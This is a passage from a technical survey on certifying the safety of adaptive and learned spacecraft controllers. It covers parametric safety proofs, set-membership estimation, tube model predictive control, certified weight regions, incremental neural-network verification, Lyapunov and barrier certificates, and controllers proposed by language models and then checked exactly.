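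Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated car that follows another car. An unknown factor multiplied the car's relative acceleration, much as $\theta$ multiplies the thrust. This factor stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps each, the algorithm had 204 fewer crashes than their earlier method, which relied on a single model. The new algorithm violated no safety constraints and earned a higher total reward.

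The comparison shows that the algorithm can learn a useful task while obeying several models at once. It is much weaker evidence about a damaged spacecraft, because the experiments started from a list that included the true model and so did not test the assumption most likely to fail. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors by hand from generated C code into Python, so the proofs did not cover the code that ran. They point to an existing tool chain that can compile such models with proofs that extend to the compiled code, which a flight project would presumably want.

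In another simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then had to avoid a pedestrian. The algorithm restored the full list of models when the car moved from the first task to the second. A spacecraft could likewise restore its full list when it moves from cruise to final approach, though it would then become cautious again.

### One proof for a whole range

The 70 per cent thruster fell between two models. Engineers could add more models, but a proof that covers every value in a range leaves no gaps. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier work to such ranges by leaving the bounds on the unknown quantities as symbols in the proof. The software fills in tighter numbers as it collects data.

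One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration is $\theta u + \varphi$, where $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $B$ is the strongest braking command, the train can count on a braking rate of at least $\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$, where $\underline{\theta}$ is the lower bound on $\theta$ and $\bar{\varphi}$ the upper bound on $\varphi$. The safety condition is the stopping formula with this worst-case rate:

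$$x + \frac{v^2}{2(\underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi})} \le e,$$

where $x$ is the train's position and $e$ the point it must not pass. When the train wants to accelerate, the software uses the upper bound on $\theta$ to work out how much speed it might gain. A spacecraft would likewise assume its thruster is weak when braking and strong when thrusting towards the obstacle.

Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The train condition meets this requirement, because raising $\underline{\theta}$ or lowering $\bar{\varphi}$ only shortens the worst-case stopping distance. Engineers prove this once, before use, and the proof covers every later tightening of the bounds.

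A spacecraft's measurements contain random noise with no firm limit, so thrust bounds calculated from them hold only with high probability. Suppose a craft at 80 per cent thrust measures its braking with a standard error of 0.002 metres per second squared per reading. For a one-in-a-million chance of error, the lower bound must be 4.75 standard errors below the average. With one reading, the bound is typically about 33 per cent thrust, which is useless if the engineers already know the thrust is at least 60 per cent. With 100 independent readings, the margin is ten times smaller and the bound is about 75 per cent, so the craft can start braking at 8.3 metres.

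Each new bound uses up part of a fixed safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers will accept. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing but the guarantee still holds. The software also must not choose readings for their favourable values or reuse a reading in a later control cycle, because either practice would let lucky readings accumulate until they produced a false bound.

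Feng and colleagues compared three learning controllers in simulations of a train on varied slopes. The unprotected controller crashed about 100 times on average during 400,000 training steps and ended with a score of about 10. The controller with fixed bounds never crashed but scored only 5.8, while the one with bounds that tightened in use never crashed and scored 9.1. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the unprotected controller crashed nearly 1,000 times in training and still crashed afterwards, while the protected ones never crashed. These results come from three random seeds per setting, in simulators that satisfied the assumptions of the proofs.

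The proofs in the case studies took a moderate amount of human work. Of the 32 statements to be proved, 27 required little or no help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Engineers still have to write the model, and the proof cannot show whether they left something out.

### Set-membership estimation

If engineers can put a firm limit on the disturbances, they can rule out parameter values with certainty instead of high probability. Control engineers call this set-membership estimation. For a model

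$$x_k = A(\theta)x_{k-1} + B(\theta)u_{k-1} + w_{k-1}, \qquad w_{k-1} \in W,$$

*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) defines the non-falsified set as all the parameter values that could have produced the latest measurement:

$$\Delta_k = \{\theta : x_k - A(\theta)x_{k-1} - B(\theta)u_{k-1} \in W\}.$$

The spacecraft keeps only the previously possible values that fit the new measurement, so $\Theta_k = \Theta_{k-1} \cap \Delta_k$. This is the list-deletion rule applied to infinitely many models. If the initial set contains the true value and the disturbance never exceeds its limit, no measurement can remove the true value. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) credits a 2019 paper by Lorenzen and colleagues with a formal proof of this for the simplified sets that such controllers use.

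Suppose the craft's thrust could be anywhere between 60 and 100 per cent, and disturbances, including measurement error, can change the observed loss of speed by at most 0.002 metres per second during each second of braking. In the first second, the craft slows by 0.0145 metres per second. The thruster must have contributed between 0.0125 and 0.0165, so its strength is between 62.5 and 82.5 per cent. In the next second, the craft slows by 0.0175, which implies a strength between 77.5 and 97.5 per cent. Only values between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent fit both measurements. For an approach at 0.5 metres per second, the first measurement reduces the distance at which braking must start from 10.42 metres to 10, and the second reduces it to 8.06.

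A third measurement of 0.016 would not narrow the range, because it would fit every value from 70 to 90 per cent. The most useful measurements are those taken when the disturbance is close to its limit. If the engineers set the limit much higher than any disturbance the craft will meet, the range stops shrinking well before it reaches the true value.

Setting the limit too low is more dangerous. Suppose the true strength is 70 per cent, but escaping gas slows the craft by an extra 0.003 metres per second in one second. The craft measures a total slowdown of 0.017 metres per second, calculates that the strength is at least 75 per cent, and plans to brake 60 centimetres too late.

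*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes conditions under which the set shrinks to the true value with probability 1. The limit on the disturbances must be tight, and the commands must vary enough to reveal every parameter. Earlier work also required the exact set, which can become very complicated as measurements add faces to it. The 2019 paper proves that a simplified set with a fixed number of faces also converges. Fixing the number of faces keeps the computing time per update predictable, which matters on board.

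### Planning for every value that remains

A controller can use the shrinking set to plan. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of commands, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. Robust adaptive MPC does this for every parameter value still in the set.

The controller computes a tube, which is a sequence of sets $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_N$ that contain every position and velocity the craft might reach. For each planned command $u$, the tube must satisfy

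$$A(\theta)x + B(\theta)u + w \in X_{j+1} \quad \text{for all } x \in X_j,\ \theta \in \Theta_k,\ w \in W.$$

The controller accepts a plan only if the whole tube meets the safety requirements. The tube must also end inside a terminal set, where a simple feedback rule can keep the craft safe indefinitely for every parameter value in the original range.

The width of the tube depends strongly on the parameter set. If the craft brakes for 20 seconds with a thrust between 60 and 100 per cent, the uncertainty in thrust alone makes its final position uncertain by 1.6 metres. If the thrust is between 77.5 and 82.5 per cent, that falls to 20 centimetres. Feedback during the manoeuvre can reduce both figures.

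Safety also requires that the controller can always find another acceptable plan, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. If it has an acceptable plan now, then one step later it can drop the command it has carried out and add one step of the simple feedback rule at the end. The old tube covered every parameter value in $\Theta_k$, so it also covers every value in the new set $\Theta_{k+1}$, which lies inside $\Theta_k$. At least one acceptable plan therefore exists at every later step.

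The safety argument fails if an update can bring back values that the controller had ruled out. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) uses statistical estimates, which can move in any direction, so it intersects each new set of possible values with the previous one to ensure that the sets only shrink. Its guarantee holds with high probability because it relies on statistical bounds that hold with high probability.

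The same method uses the whole parameter set to enforce safety and a single best estimate to improve performance. This is useful for on-board updates because a poor estimate may waste fuel, but the spacecraft must still satisfy the safety requirements for every value in the set.

*Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) shows that when an update changes the parameter set or the best estimate, the controller must solve a new planning problem that isn't guaranteed in advance to have a solution. The paper proves feasibility separately for different kinds of update, and its algorithm can fall back on the previous step's problem.

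Most of this theory started with linear equations and constant parameters, as in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019). Papers from 2026 extend it to nonlinear systems (*Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning*), states that the sensors measure only partly (*Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*), and parameters that change with time (*Adaptive Data-Driven Min-Max MPC for Linear Time-Varying Systems*).

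### Spacecraft simulations and a laboratory test

In *Capturing Tumbling Objects in Orbit with Adaptive Tube Model Predictive Control*, John Sabu (2023) simulated a spacecraft docking with tumbling debris. The spacecraft did not have values for the eccentricity of the debris's orbit (how far the orbit departs from a circle) or the atmospheric drag on the debris.

| Unknown quantity | True value | Range at the start | Range after learning |
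|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital eccentricity | 0.125 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.110 to 0.137 |
| Drag constant (× 10⁻⁷) | 1.300 | 0 to 5 | 1.297 to 1.326 |

Without tubes, the spacecraft repeatedly broke the rule for avoiding collisions with the debris. With tubes but no learning, it avoided a collision but could not dock, because the tube was too wide for it to get close enough. With both tubes and learning, it docked. This illustrates the benefit of updating the model on board instead of simply remaining cautious. However, the result comes from a single simulated scenario, and the spacecraft stopped learning before the docking phase began.

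In *Robust Control and Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Proximity Operations with Uncertainty*, Oestreich (2021) simulated the interception of a tumbling object with unknown inertia. An online tube method performed better than standard robust control and depended less on how well engineers had estimated the uncertainty beforehand.

Pushing too hard on a jammed solar panel can break it. In *Safe On-Orbit Dislodging of Deployable Structures via Robust Adaptive MPC*, Gao, Danielson and colleagues (2025) considered a robot arm that has to free such a panel without knowing the hinge's stiffness or friction, or exactly where and at what angle the arm grips the panel. Their controller narrows the range of possible values after each measurement, then widens it slightly in case the values have drifted.

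The new controller was tested in a zero-gravity simulation and then in a laboratory, where one robot arm pushed on a hinged panel attached to a satellite mock-up held by another arm. It stayed within the limits on force and torque, while two conventional controllers exceeded them. However, the laboratory test took place in normal gravity, and the theorem that a safe plan always exists relies on strong assumptions: the controller already has a safe plan at the beginning, and one fixed feedback rule stabilises the panel for every parameter value in the initial range.

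Iskender and Ling (2026), in *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Elliptical-Orbit Rendezvous Under Mass Uncertainty*, give an example of a model that is accurate enough in one place but not in another. They simulated a spacecraft approaching a sample container in orbit around Mars from 300 kilometres away. The equations that predict the spacecraft's motion relative to the container are approximations that become less accurate with distance. Iskender and Ling calculated the distance beyond which the approximation error would exceed the disturbance that the controller was built to handle.

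When the controller makes a decision every 600 seconds, the limit is 13.2 kilometres. The approach starts about 23 times farther out, where the error is hundreds of times larger than the permitted disturbance. Adjusting the spacecraft's mass or thrust in those equations could not make the guarantee valid there, and the controller would keep operating as usual. Iskender and Ling restored the guarantee for this phase by describing the motion with orbital elements (the numbers that define an orbit's size, shape and orientation) instead of relative positions.

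Their design allows for errors of up to 10 per cent in the spacecraft's mass, but they switched this allowance off in the 500 simulated approaches they report for each scenario. The successful dockings therefore do not test the method under uncertain mass. They also say that they do not claim recursive feasibility.

### The cost of a wide set

A wider initial set is more likely to contain the true model, but it makes the spacecraft more cautious from the start. At 0.5 metres per second, the craft in the stopping example must start braking at 20.8 metres if its thrust could be as low as 30 per cent, and at 62.5 metres if it could be as low as 10 per cent. To take a photograph from 15 metres, the craft must first rule out the lowest thrust levels or approach more slowly.

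A tube-based controller must also reserve part of its control authority to correct for disturbances, as *The ReSWARM Microgravity Flight Experiments* (2023) explains. A spacecraft with a weak thruster has less thrust to spare for this, and it may also have the widest range of possible faults to cover.

Caution can make a task impossible. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to find a bridge across a river in the dark. It crossed safely after learning where the bridge was. With fixed safety rules, it never fell in, but it also never learned to cross.

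Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that in every state, at least one command is permitted under all the remaining models, but sometimes no such command exists. The assumption is easy to meet when the models differ in thrust strength, because braking is right under every model. It is much harder to meet when two models require opposite commands, as they would after a fault that might have reversed the thruster's direction.

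Suppose the craft is 7 metres away, closing at 0.5 metres per second, and makes one decision per second. Its thruster has full strength but may be reversed, which gives two possible models. Coasting for one second is safe under both, because the craft would still be 6.5 metres away and needs 6.25 metres to stop. At 6.5 metres, coasting for another second would leave too little room under both models, and firing in either direction is dangerous under one of them. The craft could still stop in time if the thruster's direction were known, but no single command is safe under both models.

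A one-second test firing would have revealed the thruster's direction safely at any distance above about 7.3 metres. Each model's proof is correct on its own, but neither shows whether any command is safe under both models. Engineers have to check before launch that, for every combination of models that might remain on the list, there is always a command that is safe under all of them.

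## Certifying a change to a learned controller before it is applied

A safety proof for a controller covers the rule the controller follows. If the spacecraft retrains the neural network that chooses its commands, the rule changes and the old proof may no longer apply. Before launch, engineers can work out how far the network's weights can move without breaking a requirement. The spacecraft may then adopt any update that stays inside this region. Alternatively, the spacecraft can check each candidate update after computing it.

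A region certified in advance takes almost no computation to use in flight, but it limits what the spacecraft can learn. Checking each update allows larger changes, but the spacecraft must finish the check on its own computer, possibly soon after a fault.

### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region $T$ that contains the network's present weights, and every network in it meets the same requirement:

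$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta, x, y)] \le \delta \quad \text{for all } \theta \in T.$$

Here $\ell$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable average of $\ell$. In their experiments, $\ell$ is one minus the accuracy. They estimate the average from held-out examples and allow for the finite size of the sample.

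A region that contains only the current weights meets this definition but permits no updates, so the aim is to find a large region. Searching over every possible shape is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mostly use boxes, which give each weight a lower and an upper limit.

They check a box with interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest output that any weights in the box could produce. For example, a single neuron might multiply its input by a weight and add a bias. If the input is 2, the weight is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the bias is between −0.1 and 0.1, the lowest output is $2 \times 0.9 - 0.1 = 1.7$ and the highest is $2 \times 1.1 + 0.1 = 2.3$. If the output must not exceed 2.5, every combination of weight and bias in this box is acceptable. If the weight instead ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, the output can reach 2.7, and the box fails.

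In a network, the output intervals of one layer become the input intervals of the next. For a classifier, the method counts an example as correct only if the lowest possible score for the correct answer is higher than the highest possible score for every other answer. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

### Enlarging the box and staying inside it

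Widening the limits on one weight leaves less room for the others. Suppose the neuron starts with a weight of 1 and a bias of 0, and the box lets them move by up to $r_w$ and $r_b$. The limit of 2.5 then requires

$$2r_w + r_b \le 0.5.$$

The values $r_w = 0.2$ and $r_b = 0.1$ just meet this condition. So do $r_w = 0.125$ and $r_b = 0.25$, which give the box with the largest area.

A real network has too many weights to solve this by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the size of the box and the requirement in one expression:

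$$L = \text{size}(T) + \lambda\,\big(\delta - \text{worst-case average of } \ell \text{ over } T\big).$$

The number $\lambda$ is a penalty for breaking the requirement. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the box to increase $L$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which it raises when the box breaks the requirement and lowers when the box meets it with a margin. Because this search is approximate, they check the finished box again before relying on it.

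In flight, the spacecraft can train its network by any method and then move every weight outside the box to the nearest limit. If training gives the neuron a weight of 1.3 and a bias of −0.05, its output is 2.55, which is too high. The spacecraft reduces the weight to 1.125, and the output falls to 2.2. The spacecraft would also reduce a weight of 1.3 if the bias were −0.2, even though the output of 2.4 would be acceptable, because a box limits each weight separately and can't allow a high weight only when the bias is low.

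This correction takes very little computing, about three million comparisons for a network with 1.55 million weights, the size of the one that Lupu and colleagues trained in orbit. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so even training on mislabelled images cannot move the weights outside the box.

The same limits could help with memory errors caused by cosmic rays. The spacecraft can detect a flipped bit that moves a weight outside its interval. If the flip leaves the weight inside, the network still meets the requirement that engineers certified for the box.

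### Experiments with images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits into five pairs, such as 0 and 1, and trained a small network on one pair after another. Networks trained this way often forget the earlier digits. After each pair, the researchers computed a new box and kept only the part that overlapped the earlier boxes, so the guarantee covered all the pairs learned so far. Over 100 runs, accuracy was generally comparable with that of established methods for reducing forgetting, most of which do not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

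Computing the box took 12.9 seconds in a timing test with two pairs of digits. The whole procedure took 43.2 seconds, compared with 16.1 for ordinary training. An earlier method that also produces guaranteed intervals took 70.1 seconds.

The boxes that left the most room for learning the next pair appeared early in the optimisation, although the box was still growing after 1,000 steps. The later growth seemed to come mostly from weights that had little effect on the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and certify each one. During training, the software can then use the nearest box or the one that gives the best results on the new data.

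They got a much larger improvement by using a few examples of the next task to choose which weights could change. In a version of the digit test where the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen, an ordinary box allowed only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Using examples from the second pair to choose the free weights, and fixing the other 82.5 per cent of the weights, raised this to 73 per cent. Without these examples, the best result was 39 per cent. Results for the improved boxes varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points.

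Engineers could simulate likely faults before a spacecraft launches and make the range of permitted updates wide enough to include those the faults would require. That range may be much less useful after a fault that nobody simulated.

Interval bounds can also be far too wide for deep networks, because interval arithmetic ignores relationships between quantities. Suppose a neuron's output is between 1.8 and 2.2, and a later layer subtracts that output from itself. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. These overestimates build up from layer to layer. Changes to the early layers pass through the most calculations, so the search may allow almost no change to those layers.

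With colour photographs, the researchers trained a whole network on the first task but updated only its final part on later tasks. In the text experiments, they used fixed large language models to turn text into lists of numbers and updated only a linear layer that classified the lists. One experiment moved from a set of toxic comments to five other hate-speech datasets, and another moved from English reviews to other languages. They obtained useful guaranteed minimums for accuracy on the original task, sometimes with a small loss on the new one. This is good evidence that the method can certify updates to a last layer, but not that it can certify useful changes throughout a large network.

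### High average accuracy can hide unsafe decisions

A controller with an average accuracy of 95 per cent is wrong in 5 per cent of the test cases, which could include all the cases closest to an obstacle. Its commands also affect which states the spacecraft enters next, so a single wrong command can lead to states that do not appear in the test data.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method from an average to a list of individual states. Engineers label an action unsafe in a state if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The network must choose a safe action in every safety-critical state.

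The network used by Anisimov and colleagues assigns a probability to each action and takes the most probable one. If a state has $n$ safe actions and their combined probability exceeds $n/(n+1)$, the network will choose a safe action, because at least one safe action has a probability above $1/(n+1)$ and all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, the combined probability must exceed 75 per cent. Anisimov and colleagues use interval bounds to find a box of weights within which the network meets this condition in every safety-critical state.

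They tested the method in Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a player must cross a grid without falling into holes. They trained a network on one layout, moved the holes and trained it on the new layout. They compared their method with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalises changes to weights important for the old task. The table shows averages over ten runs.

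| Training on the new layout | Safety-critical states with a safe choice, old layout | Safe journeys, old layout | Success on the new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Weights kept inside the box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor measure of safety because it can be higher or lower than the percentage of safe journeys. A network that chose correctly in 94 per cent of the safety-critical states completed only 60 per cent of its journeys safely, because one wrong choice on the usual route is enough to cause a fall. In a second game, where the player collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the two other methods made safe choices in 93 per cent of the safety-critical states, but all their journeys were safe because the player never reached the remaining states.

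This method would be difficult to apply directly to a spacecraft. The proof needs a finite list of states, and three coordinates of position and three of velocity, with 100 values each, already give a trillion combinations. Because a spacecraft has momentum, engineers would also have to label as unsafe every state from which a collision is unavoidable, not only the collision itself.

The guarantee also covers only the old task, but a spacecraft usually updates its controller because something has changed. If a thruster has weakened, a certified box based on the healthy thruster would still allow the craft to brake too late. Engineers could instead label the actions for the weakest thruster they consider possible, but the controller would then be more cautious from the beginning.

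Certified regions are easier to apply to a network that interprets sensor data, such as one that finds the Moon in an image. The old images have the same correct answers after an update, and average accuracy on them is a meaningful measure. Engineers still need a separate argument to show that the remaining errors can't cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

### Reusing an old proof for a new network

If an update falls outside the certified region, the spacecraft can try to verify the new network directly. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the sign of every neuron's input is known, the network reduces to a linear formula and is easy to check. But with 40 such neurons, there are about a trillion possible combinations of signs.

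A verifier can avoid most of these combinations by using branch and bound. It first calculates a rough bound on the network's output. If that bound proves the requirement, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it picks one neuron, treats positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases, and calculates a tighter bound for each. It keeps splitting cases, forming a tree, until it has proved every case or found a network input that breaks the requirement.

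The proof for a slightly changed network often needs a tree of splits similar to the one in the old proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore save the old tree. Their tool, IVAN, removes the splits that did little to tighten the bounds and starts the new proof from what remains. It also favours the kinds of split that worked well in the old proof. In an example with four neurons, IVAN calculates three bounds, compared with nine for a proof from scratch.

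The tests of IVAN used networks whose weights had been rounded to save memory, a common step before putting a network on a small computer. For image classifiers, IVAN was 2.4 times faster on average than verifying from scratch. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. For networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it was 3.8 times faster on average. Easy proofs sometimes became slightly slower because handling the tree from the earlier proof took extra time.

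IVAN's speed advantage over a new proof shrinks as the weights change more. Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in five image networks. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was between 1.29 and 1.97 times as fast as a new proof. At 10 per cent, it was slower for four of the five networks. Its results were still valid, but the old splits had become less useful. This method could help a spacecraft that makes small, regular corrections, but one that retrains heavily after a fault may need a new proof.

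Other researchers also shorten verification by reusing earlier work. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) reuses earlier calculations when the network or its range of inputs changes. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method for networks that had failed an earlier check. The method first searches the case that contained the old counterexample. If it finds no counterexample there, it returns to the old proofs of the other cases. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) is about reusing parts of a proof for several requirements on the same network.

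For a change to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues give a simple formula for how much change an old proof can tolerate. Suppose the requirement is $c^\top y \ge 0$, where $y$ is the network's output and $c$ a list of fixed numbers, and the old proof shows that $c^\top y$ is always at least $m$. The proof still works if

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \frac{m}{\|c\|_2\,\eta}.$$

Here $\|\Delta W\|_F$ is the size of the weight change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights, and $\eta$ is the largest Euclidean norm of any feature vector that can reach the last layer. The change can lower $c^\top y$ by at most $\|c\|_2\,\|\Delta W\|_F\,\eta$, so this condition keeps the decrease smaller than the margin $m$.

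If $m = 0.5$, $\|c\|_2 = 1$ and $\eta = 5$, the Euclidean norm of the weight change can be at most 0.1. An update that moves 100 weights by 0.01 each just meets this limit. The spacecraft can check the limit with one pass through the changed weights, so the method suits controllers that adapt only their last layer, including some used for rendezvous.

Tools for verifying neural networks normally prove something about the network alone, such as that inputs in one range always produce outputs in another. To show that a spacecraft remains safe, the proof must also include the equations that describe how the spacecraft responds to each output.

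### Certificates are hard to find but can be easy to check

Control engineers often prove that a closed loop is safe by finding a Lyapunov function or a barrier function $V$ of the state. A Lyapunov function resembles stored energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step, so the system approaches the goal. A barrier function is low where the system starts and high in unsafe states. If no step can take it from low to high, the system never becomes unsafe.

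Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, combine the two in one certificate for a spacecraft that has to reach a docking region. It must meet four conditions:

- In every starting state, $V \le \beta$.
- In every unsafe state, $V \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha > \beta$.
- If the craft is outside the goal and $V \le \beta$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$.
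- $V$ never falls below a fixed number $\gamma$.

Because $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and falls until the craft reaches the goal, the craft cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. $V$ cannot fall forever, so the craft reaches the goal within about $(\beta-\gamma)/\varepsilon$ steps. If $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this takes at most 100 steps.

For simple equations, checking a certificate takes very little work. Suppose $x$ is a spacecraft's distance from its intended position in metres, and the error grows by 5 per cent per step if the spacecraft does nothing:

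$$x' = 1.05x + bu.$$

The command is $u$, and $b$ describes how strongly the thruster responds. The spacecraft estimates that $b = 1.0$, and a candidate update sets $u = -1.8x$. Each step then multiplies the error by $1.05 - 1.8 = -0.75$. The craft overshoots, but an error of 1 metre shrinks to about 6 centimetres after ten steps.

If $b$ is actually 1.2, each step multiplies the error by $1.05 - 2.16 = -1.11$. After ten steps, a 1-metre error grows to 2.8 metres. A checker that requires safety for every $b$ from 0.6 to 1.2 would therefore reject this update, even though the update works well at the estimated value of $b$.

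With $V = x^2$, the checker only has to confirm that the factor stays between −1 and 1. The factor is linear in $b$, so testing $b = 0.6$ and $b = 1.2$ is enough. Any rule $u = -kx$ with $k$ between about 0.084 and 1.708 passes. The best worst-case result is at $k = 1.17$, where the error shrinks by at least 64 per cent per step.

A rule can pass this test and still let the craft exceed its limits. Suppose the error must never exceed 5 metres and an outside force can add up to 0.5 metres per step. With $k = 1.7$ and $b = 1.2$, the factor is −0.99, so the error would slowly shrink without the outside force. From 5 metres, however, the next error could be $0.99 \times 5 + 0.5 = 5.45$ metres, so the barrier condition rejects this rule. It accepts the rule with $k = 1.17$, because the next error could then be at most 2.3 metres.

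A spacecraft with several positions and velocities needs a more general certificate. For a controller $u = Kz$, where $z$ is the list of positions and velocities, engineers often use $V = z^\top P z$, where $P$ is a matrix. If the controlled craft follows $z' = Az$, then $V$ shrinks by a factor of at least $\rho$ at every step when

$$\rho P - A^\top P A$$

is positive definite, meaning that it gives a positive number for every nonzero state. A computer can check this by ordinary elimination. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), elimination leaves the pivots 2 and 2.5. Both are positive, so the matrix passes. For the rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), it leaves 1 and −1, and the matrix fails.

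Finding $K$ and $P$ together is much harder, because $A$ depends on $K$ and the condition contains products of the unknowns. The search may take minutes or hours, but safety does not depend on the search software being correct. If the checker works correctly, a faulty search can waste time but cannot make the spacecraft accept a $K$ and $P$ that fail the condition.

Checking again takes a lot of computation when the controller and certificate are neural networks. Mandal and colleagues trained both together and used the Marabou verifier to look for states that broke the conditions. They added any such states to the training data and repeated the process until Marabou found none.

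They also tested whether a docking network would always either slow the craft down or bring it closer to the target within a few steps. A network with two layers of 256 neurons took too long to verify and failed the test in many regions. In one case, the craft moved steadily away from its target before turning round. They changed the training and reduced each layer to 20 neurons. The new network passed in all 71 regions they checked. Verification took a median of 1.76 seconds per region, but the slowest region took 4,296 seconds, and all 71 took nearly four hours in total. This did not prove that the craft would dock, which they say would require proving a further property.

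### Controllers proposed by a language model

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (October 2026) applied the separation between searching and checking to spacecraft control in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*. They asked language models to propose controllers with certificates, and accepted only those that passed an exact check. The title refers to proof-carrying code, an older idea in which a computer runs an untrusted program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety.

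One of their problems was the last 1.1 to 1.3 metres of a docking. The controller had the form $u = Kz$, and the certificate was the function $V = z^\top P z$. The language model did not write any control software. It only chose 24 numbers that fixed $K$ and $P$. The search worked as follows:

1. Start with a group of candidate designs.
2. Ask the language model for eight new designs every third round, and create the rest by making random changes to existing designs.
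3. Check whether each certificate proves that the craft will dock and obey its speed limit.
4. Keep the best designs, ranking those with valid certificates first, and repeat.

The checker used exact fractions. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers, and in one case rounding gave a docking time of 10,000 steps when the correct bound was 10,001. For the best design from each method, the researchers also generated a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

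The spacecraft would carry only the finished formula for $K$. Calculating a command takes a few multiplications, without the language model or any neural network. Jain and colleagues chose this design because learned controllers are harder to inspect and verify. The language model can produce strange or poor suggestions during the search, but only those that pass the check become results.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced designs with a median guaranteed docking time of 38.5 steps, compared with 52 for the best standard method without a language model. However, a conventional optimiser that also adjusted the certificate reached 40, and the researchers detected no difference between it and the leading language models. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the controller and certificate together.

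Another experiment tested whether it was enough to check certificates at the end. The researchers changed designs at random and ranked them by simulated cost. When they reserved half of the places in each round for designs with valid certificates, 515 of 10,120 new designs passed the check, compared with none without this rule. They then tried to find new certificates for 9,399 controllers from the unchecked search, and had found two after 3.7 hours of computing.

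The rejected controllers may have been safe, and other kinds of certificate might have worked. The result also comes from only one docking problem. Still, it suggests that a spacecraft should train a controller to pass the checker as well as to perform well, because one trained for performance alone may fail certification.

The designs also showed how much a certificate depends on the spacecraft model. The researchers halved the strength of one thruster and checked the old designs again. Only one of the 20 designs from a text-only version of GPT-6 Astra still had a valid certificate, while every design from the conventional methods did. The researchers then told the language model about the weak thruster and started a new search. It found certified designs in all four completed runs, with a median docking time of 38 steps, close to the original 38.5. A spacecraft would first have to detect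 the fault and estimate the thruster's weakness accurately enough for the new certificate to apply.

Other assumptions also matter. The main docking search allowed unlimited thrust, but when the researchers later imposed a limit of 0.2 metres per second squared, 11 of the 12 best designs still passed. The docking designs kept the craft within the 2-centimetre tolerance only if position errors were no more than about half a millimetre to a millimetre, which would be demanding for a real navigation system. In a separate problem, where the spacecraft followed a moving target, modelling continuous thrust between commands more accurately increased the guaranteed distance for the six best designs by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7.

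The checking system had a serious defect at first. A specially written file could fake the report of which assumptions a proof used, and the system accepted a "proof" of a false statement. The researchers replaced that report with an independent check. An on-board checker would need similar scrutiny, because an error in it could let through any number of bad updates.

### Time and computing power

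The published times vary widely with the kind of check.

| Calculation | Time |
|---|---|
| Certify a region of weights for a small image network | 12.9 seconds |
| Verify an updated image network, in IVAN's best case | 1.7 seconds, or 75.5 without reuse |
| Verify one region of states for a small docking network | 0.02 to 4,296 seconds |
| Check a certificate for a linear docking controller | Milliseconds |

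None of these times was measured on a flight processor. Ugare and colleagues used 64 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used two data-centre graphics processors. Hobbs and colleagues came closest to flight conditions when they measured simpler run-time checks on processors suitable for space, where most checks took well under 2 milliseconds.

Engineers can compute a certified region on Earth, so the 12.9 seconds this takes need not matter in flight. Checking a linear controller involves small matrices and would probably remain practical on a much slower computer, although arithmetic with exact fractions is slower than ordinary arithmetic. The time needed to fully verify a neural network is much less predictable. A typical region may take seconds, but a spacecraft approaching an asteroid has to allow enough time for the slowest region.

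### When an update fails the check

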